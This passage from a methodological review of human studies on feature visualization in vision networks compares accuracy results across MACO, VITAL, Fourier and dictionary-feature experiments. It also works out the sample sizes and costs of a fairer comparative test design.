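The 87% is hard to interpret because nobody in VITAL's study answered without images. Suppose the questions were as easy as those in MACO's pilot study, where people without images were right 83% of the time. The Fourier images would then have raised accuracy by only four points, or 0.34 in log-odds. The gain was 0.26 in MACO's main study and 0.30 in the 2021 occlusion study. On this assumption, the benefit was about equally small in all three studies, and VITAL's questions were easier. The assumption may be wrong, though, since the pilot used class outputs.

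The two studies also showed people different Fourier images. Fel and colleagues made theirs with ten kinds of random transformation, whereas Görgün and colleagues used MACO's crops and noise.

Scores can shift even when researchers try to repeat a test. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues repeated the activation-prediction task with photographs, using 80 ResNet50 units from the 2023 study, in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024; journal version 2026). Participants scored 78.8±1.5%, compared with about 83.0±2.0% in 2023. Some units differed slightly because the researchers had to measure them one step later in the network, and the participants came from another recruitment platform. The researchers reasonably considered this a successful replication. But a four-point shift could hide a real difference between two visualization methods, or be mistaken for one, if the methods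 were tested in separate studies.

### Easy and hard questions

A five-point gain means different things at different levels of difficulty. For example, if a better image always multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.5, it would add more points at some levels than at others.

| Accuracy with the old image | Accuracy with the better image | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 10.0 |
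| 80% | 85.7% | 5.7 |
| 95% | 96.6% | 1.6 |

VITAL's lead over MACO on inner units, from 89% to 95%, multiplies the odds by 2.5. Accentuation's larger lead over no explanation, from 50.3% to 58.4%, multiplies them by only 1.4. (VITAL's figure is much less certain, because it depends on a difference of about eight answers.)

Very hard questions can also hide differences between methods. When Zimmermann and colleagues made the questions harder in 2023 by using less extreme query photographs, scores with synthetic images fell almost to chance. Two methods that both score 50% on such questions may differ a lot on easier ones.

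Some questions can also be partly answered by elimination, as Colin and colleagues found in a control experiment. ResNet-50 scored 83% in the original task and ViT-B/32 scored 80%, while their control scores were 60.0% and 53.6%. Subtracting the control scores reverses the order, putting ResNet-50 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 about 26 points above its own. Subtraction is a crude correction, since a person who understands the unit doesn't need to eliminate anything, but it shows that a three-point lead can come from the questions.

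### Class outputs and inner units

A method that makes objects easier to recognize may do well on class outputs without helping people understand inner units.

VITAL's occlusion study is the only one in the table in which people predicted the behaviour of both class outputs and inner units. Every method that can visualize both scored slightly lower on inner units: 95% instead of 100% for VITAL, 89% instead of 93% for MACO, and 87% instead of 90% for the Fourier method. The study used four class outputs and nine inner units, so the difference could come from the particular units chosen. The scores are also so high that they leave little room for a gap to appear.

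### One reference image or nine

The number of images shown affects scores for photographs as much as for any synthetic method. In the second experiment by Borowski and colleagues, people scored 73% with one strongly activating photograph and 91% with nine photographs from each end of the unit's activation range. They scored 72% with nine synthetic images from each end. Comparing those synthetic images with the single photograph would have shown almost no difference, although photographs led by 19 points when people saw the same number of each.

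### Ratings and predictions

In VITAL's first study, its images of inner units received about ten times as many high ratings as MACO's. In its second study, people predicted inner units' behaviour only six points better with VITAL than with MACO. The scales differ, so we can't compare these leads directly, but people can like one method's images much more without predicting much better from them.

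People can also feel that they understand something when they don't, so a study that collects only confidence ratings can mislead. Colin and colleagues asked people to describe the patterns that six networks had learned and to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. DINOv2, a network trained without labels, had the highest average confidence, at 3.68. But different people's descriptions agreed least for this network, and people were worst at locating its patterns in new photographs.

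### Why beating the Fourier method is not enough

If photographs beat the Fourier method in one study and MACO beats it by a wider margin in another, that doesn't establish that MACO would beat photographs, because the two studies test people differently.

Whether MACO ranks ahead of photographs depends on which study supplies the figure for photographs. MACO without its mask beat the Fourier method by 0.66 in log-odds. Photographs beat the same method by 0.93 and 1.37 in the two activation-prediction experiments of 2020, which would put MACO behind photographs. But photographs and Fourier images tied in the 2021 occlusion task, which would put MACO ahead.

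The occlusion figure comes from the same kind of task that MACO's study used, but the 2021 study tested inner units with nine images each, while MACO's tested class outputs with four. Photographs of peacocks would probably have helped far more with MACO's questions than photographs did with the inner units in 2021. Only a test that includes both MACO images and photographs can show which is better.

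### Testing neurons and dictionary features

The studies in the table differ in how they explain a unit, but researchers also have to decide what to explain. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things, so no single visual feature explains it. With *dictionary learning*, researchers look for patterns of activation across many neurons, in the hope that each pattern stands for one thing.

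Colin and colleagues compared the two in three online experiments. For each of 80 neurons, they collected the 300 photographs that activated it most. They then used a program called CRAFT to approximate the activations of the neuron's whole layer as sums of ten patterns, and kept the pattern that was most often the strongest. If a neuron responds to cats and cars, for example, one pattern may capture the cats and another the cars.

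The task was activation prediction, and the explanations consisted only of photographs: nine that strongly activated the neuron or pattern and nine for contrast. The researchers recruited 481 people and analyzed data from 392.

| Experiment | Network | People analyzed | Neurons | Dictionary features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | 133 | 78.8±1.5% | 83.5±1.4% |
| II, with matched categories | ResNet50 | 130 | 76.2±1.6% | 85.1±1.4% |
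| III, with matched categories | VGG16 | 129 | 77.1±1.6% | 81.5±1.5% |

Dictionary features scored significantly higher each time. In Experiments II and III, the researchers addressed a version of the elimination problem by choosing contrast photographs from the same ImageNet categories as the strongly activating ones, or from broader categories when they found no match. The gap for ResNet50 grew from 4.7 points to 8.9. After looking through the trials, the researchers judged that the matching had only partly solved the problem.

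The advantage may not extend to every dictionary feature, because the researchers kept only the most common of the ten patterns for each neuron. But changing what the photographs explained moved scores by four to nine points, about as much as VITAL's lead over its rivals on inner units. Comparisons of visualization methods should therefore test both neurons and dictionary features. If two methods tie on neurons, it may be because the neurons have no single pattern to visualize.

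### Finding a feature in a new photograph

A test can also prevent people from answering by elimination by not giving them two options. In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, a 2026 conference abstract, Colin, Oliver and Serre showed people a MACO image, photographs and heatmaps together, then asked them to click where they expected a feature in a new photograph.

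The study covered dictionary features from six vision transformers. The researchers chose one photograph from each of ImageNet's broader categories and tested the three features that mattered most to the network's prediction for that photograph. This gave 1,677 trials per network. The study had 228 participants, about 40 per network.

To score a click, a program looks up the heatmap value at that point and finds the percentage of the photograph's pixels with a lower value. It then rescales this percentile so that the heatmap's mean value scores 50. Suppose the mean is at the 60th percentile. A click at the 90th percentile is three-quarters of the way from the mean to the top, so it scores 50 + 50 × (90 − 60)/(100 − 60) = 87.5. A click at the 30th percentile is halfway between the bottom and the mean, so it scores 25.

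A ViT-B trained on labelled photographs had the highest click score, 86, and DINOv2 had the lowest, 71. The researchers also tested whether networks have clearer features when their measures of similarity match people's judgments. Agreement with people on broad differences, such as animals against plants, correlated with the click scores (r = 0.84, p = 0.04), while agreement on fine visual differences did not (r = −0.41, p = 0.42). With only six networks, both correlations are uncertain.

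Colin and colleagues treat a score of 50 as chance, but in the example above, a click at a random point would score 45 on average. People also don't click at random. Without an explanation, they would probably click on the main object, which may often be right, but the study had no group without explanations to measure this. The score also depends on the heatmap method. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with a second method in their longer paper, the networks' scores fell by 6 to 14 points, although their order stayed broadly similar.

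Researchers could use the same task to find out which kind of image helps, by showing one group only the MACO image, another only the photographs, and a third both.

### A design that could settle the question

A fair test of a new method would use the same units and the same query photographs for every group. One group would see nine natural exemplars, and another would see nine images made with the new method. A third would see nine images mixed from both kinds, so that a higher score couldn't come from seeing more images. A fourth would see no explanation, to measure how well people do from the queries alone.

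The units should be a random sample from several layers, with a separate sample of dictionary features. Researchers would have to fix the new method's settings before looking at these units. The query photographs should come from a separate part of the dataset, because VITAL and feature accentuation build their images from photographs and might otherwise reuse the ones in the test.

The queries should range from pairs at the extremes of each unit's activation to pairs whose activations differ only moderately. If photographs help people more on easy queries but the new method helps more on hard ones, an average over all queries would hide both results. Choosing the contrast photographs from matching categories would make it harder to answer by elimination, and the clicking task could serve as a second measure because it doesn't allow elimination.

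The analysis should treat the units as the sample and compare the groups' scores on each unit. The published tests mostly don't do this. Fel and colleagues assumed in their regression that MACO's images help equally with every class. Colin and colleagues compared participants' average scores, and the accentuation study probably did too.

### How many units the test needs

Suppose people are right 80% of the time with photographs and 85% with the new method. The usual formula for the number of independent answers needed in each group is

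n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.85 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.20] / (0.85 − 0.80)² ≈ 900.

The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

Answers about the same unit aren't independent, because some units are easier than others. A *within-unit correlation* of 0.1 means that the units' true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. With m answers per unit, this correlation multiplies the required number of answers by 1 + (m − 1) × 0.1. For 20 answers per unit the factor is 2.9, so each group needs about 2,600 answers from about 130 units.

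| Answers per unit | Units needed | Answers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 |
| 5 | 250 | 1,260 |
| 20 | 130 | 2,600 |
| 50 | 106 | 5,300 |

Collecting more answers about each unit soon stops helping. Even with unlimited answers per unit, the test would need about 90 units. VITAL tested nine inner units, and its percentages imply 14 answers for each. By the same formula, a test of that size could reliably detect only a gap of at least about 17 points, such as 80% against 97%.

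Colin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a pilot study of 80 DINOv2 neurons. They repeatedly drew smaller samples from their data and measured how much the average score varied. Its standard deviation, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.014 with 30 neurons and all their answers, and 0.028 with all 80 neurons but only three answers for each. They therefore spent their main budget on more features.

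However, their figures make small samples look more reliable than they are. The average for a sample of 60 neurons varied by only 0.006, but that sample contained three-quarters of the neurons it was meant to represent. The published values are consistent with a standard deviation of about 0.10 between neurons, so the average for 60 neurons drawn from a whole network would vary by about 0.013, more than twice as much.

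Using the same units in every group could reduce the number needed, because a unit that is hard with every kind of image affects all groups equally. If the units' true accuracies with photographs and with the new method had a correlation of 0.5, about 86 units would be enough. But Zimmermann and colleagues found a moderate correlation between scores with natural and synthetic images in only a few networks, and no general trend, so it is safer to plan for 130 units.

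Such a study would be affordable. If each person answers 40 questions, as in the experiments on dictionary features, each of the four groups needs about 65 people, or 260 in total. At the $2.75 per person that Colin and colleagues paid, they would cost about $715, before platform fees and replacements for careless participants. Detecting a five-point difference separately at three levels of difficulty would take three times as many answers and cost about $2,150.

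With 130 units, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in scores would extend about 3.5 points either way, so a tie would make a five-point advantage for either kind of image unlikely.
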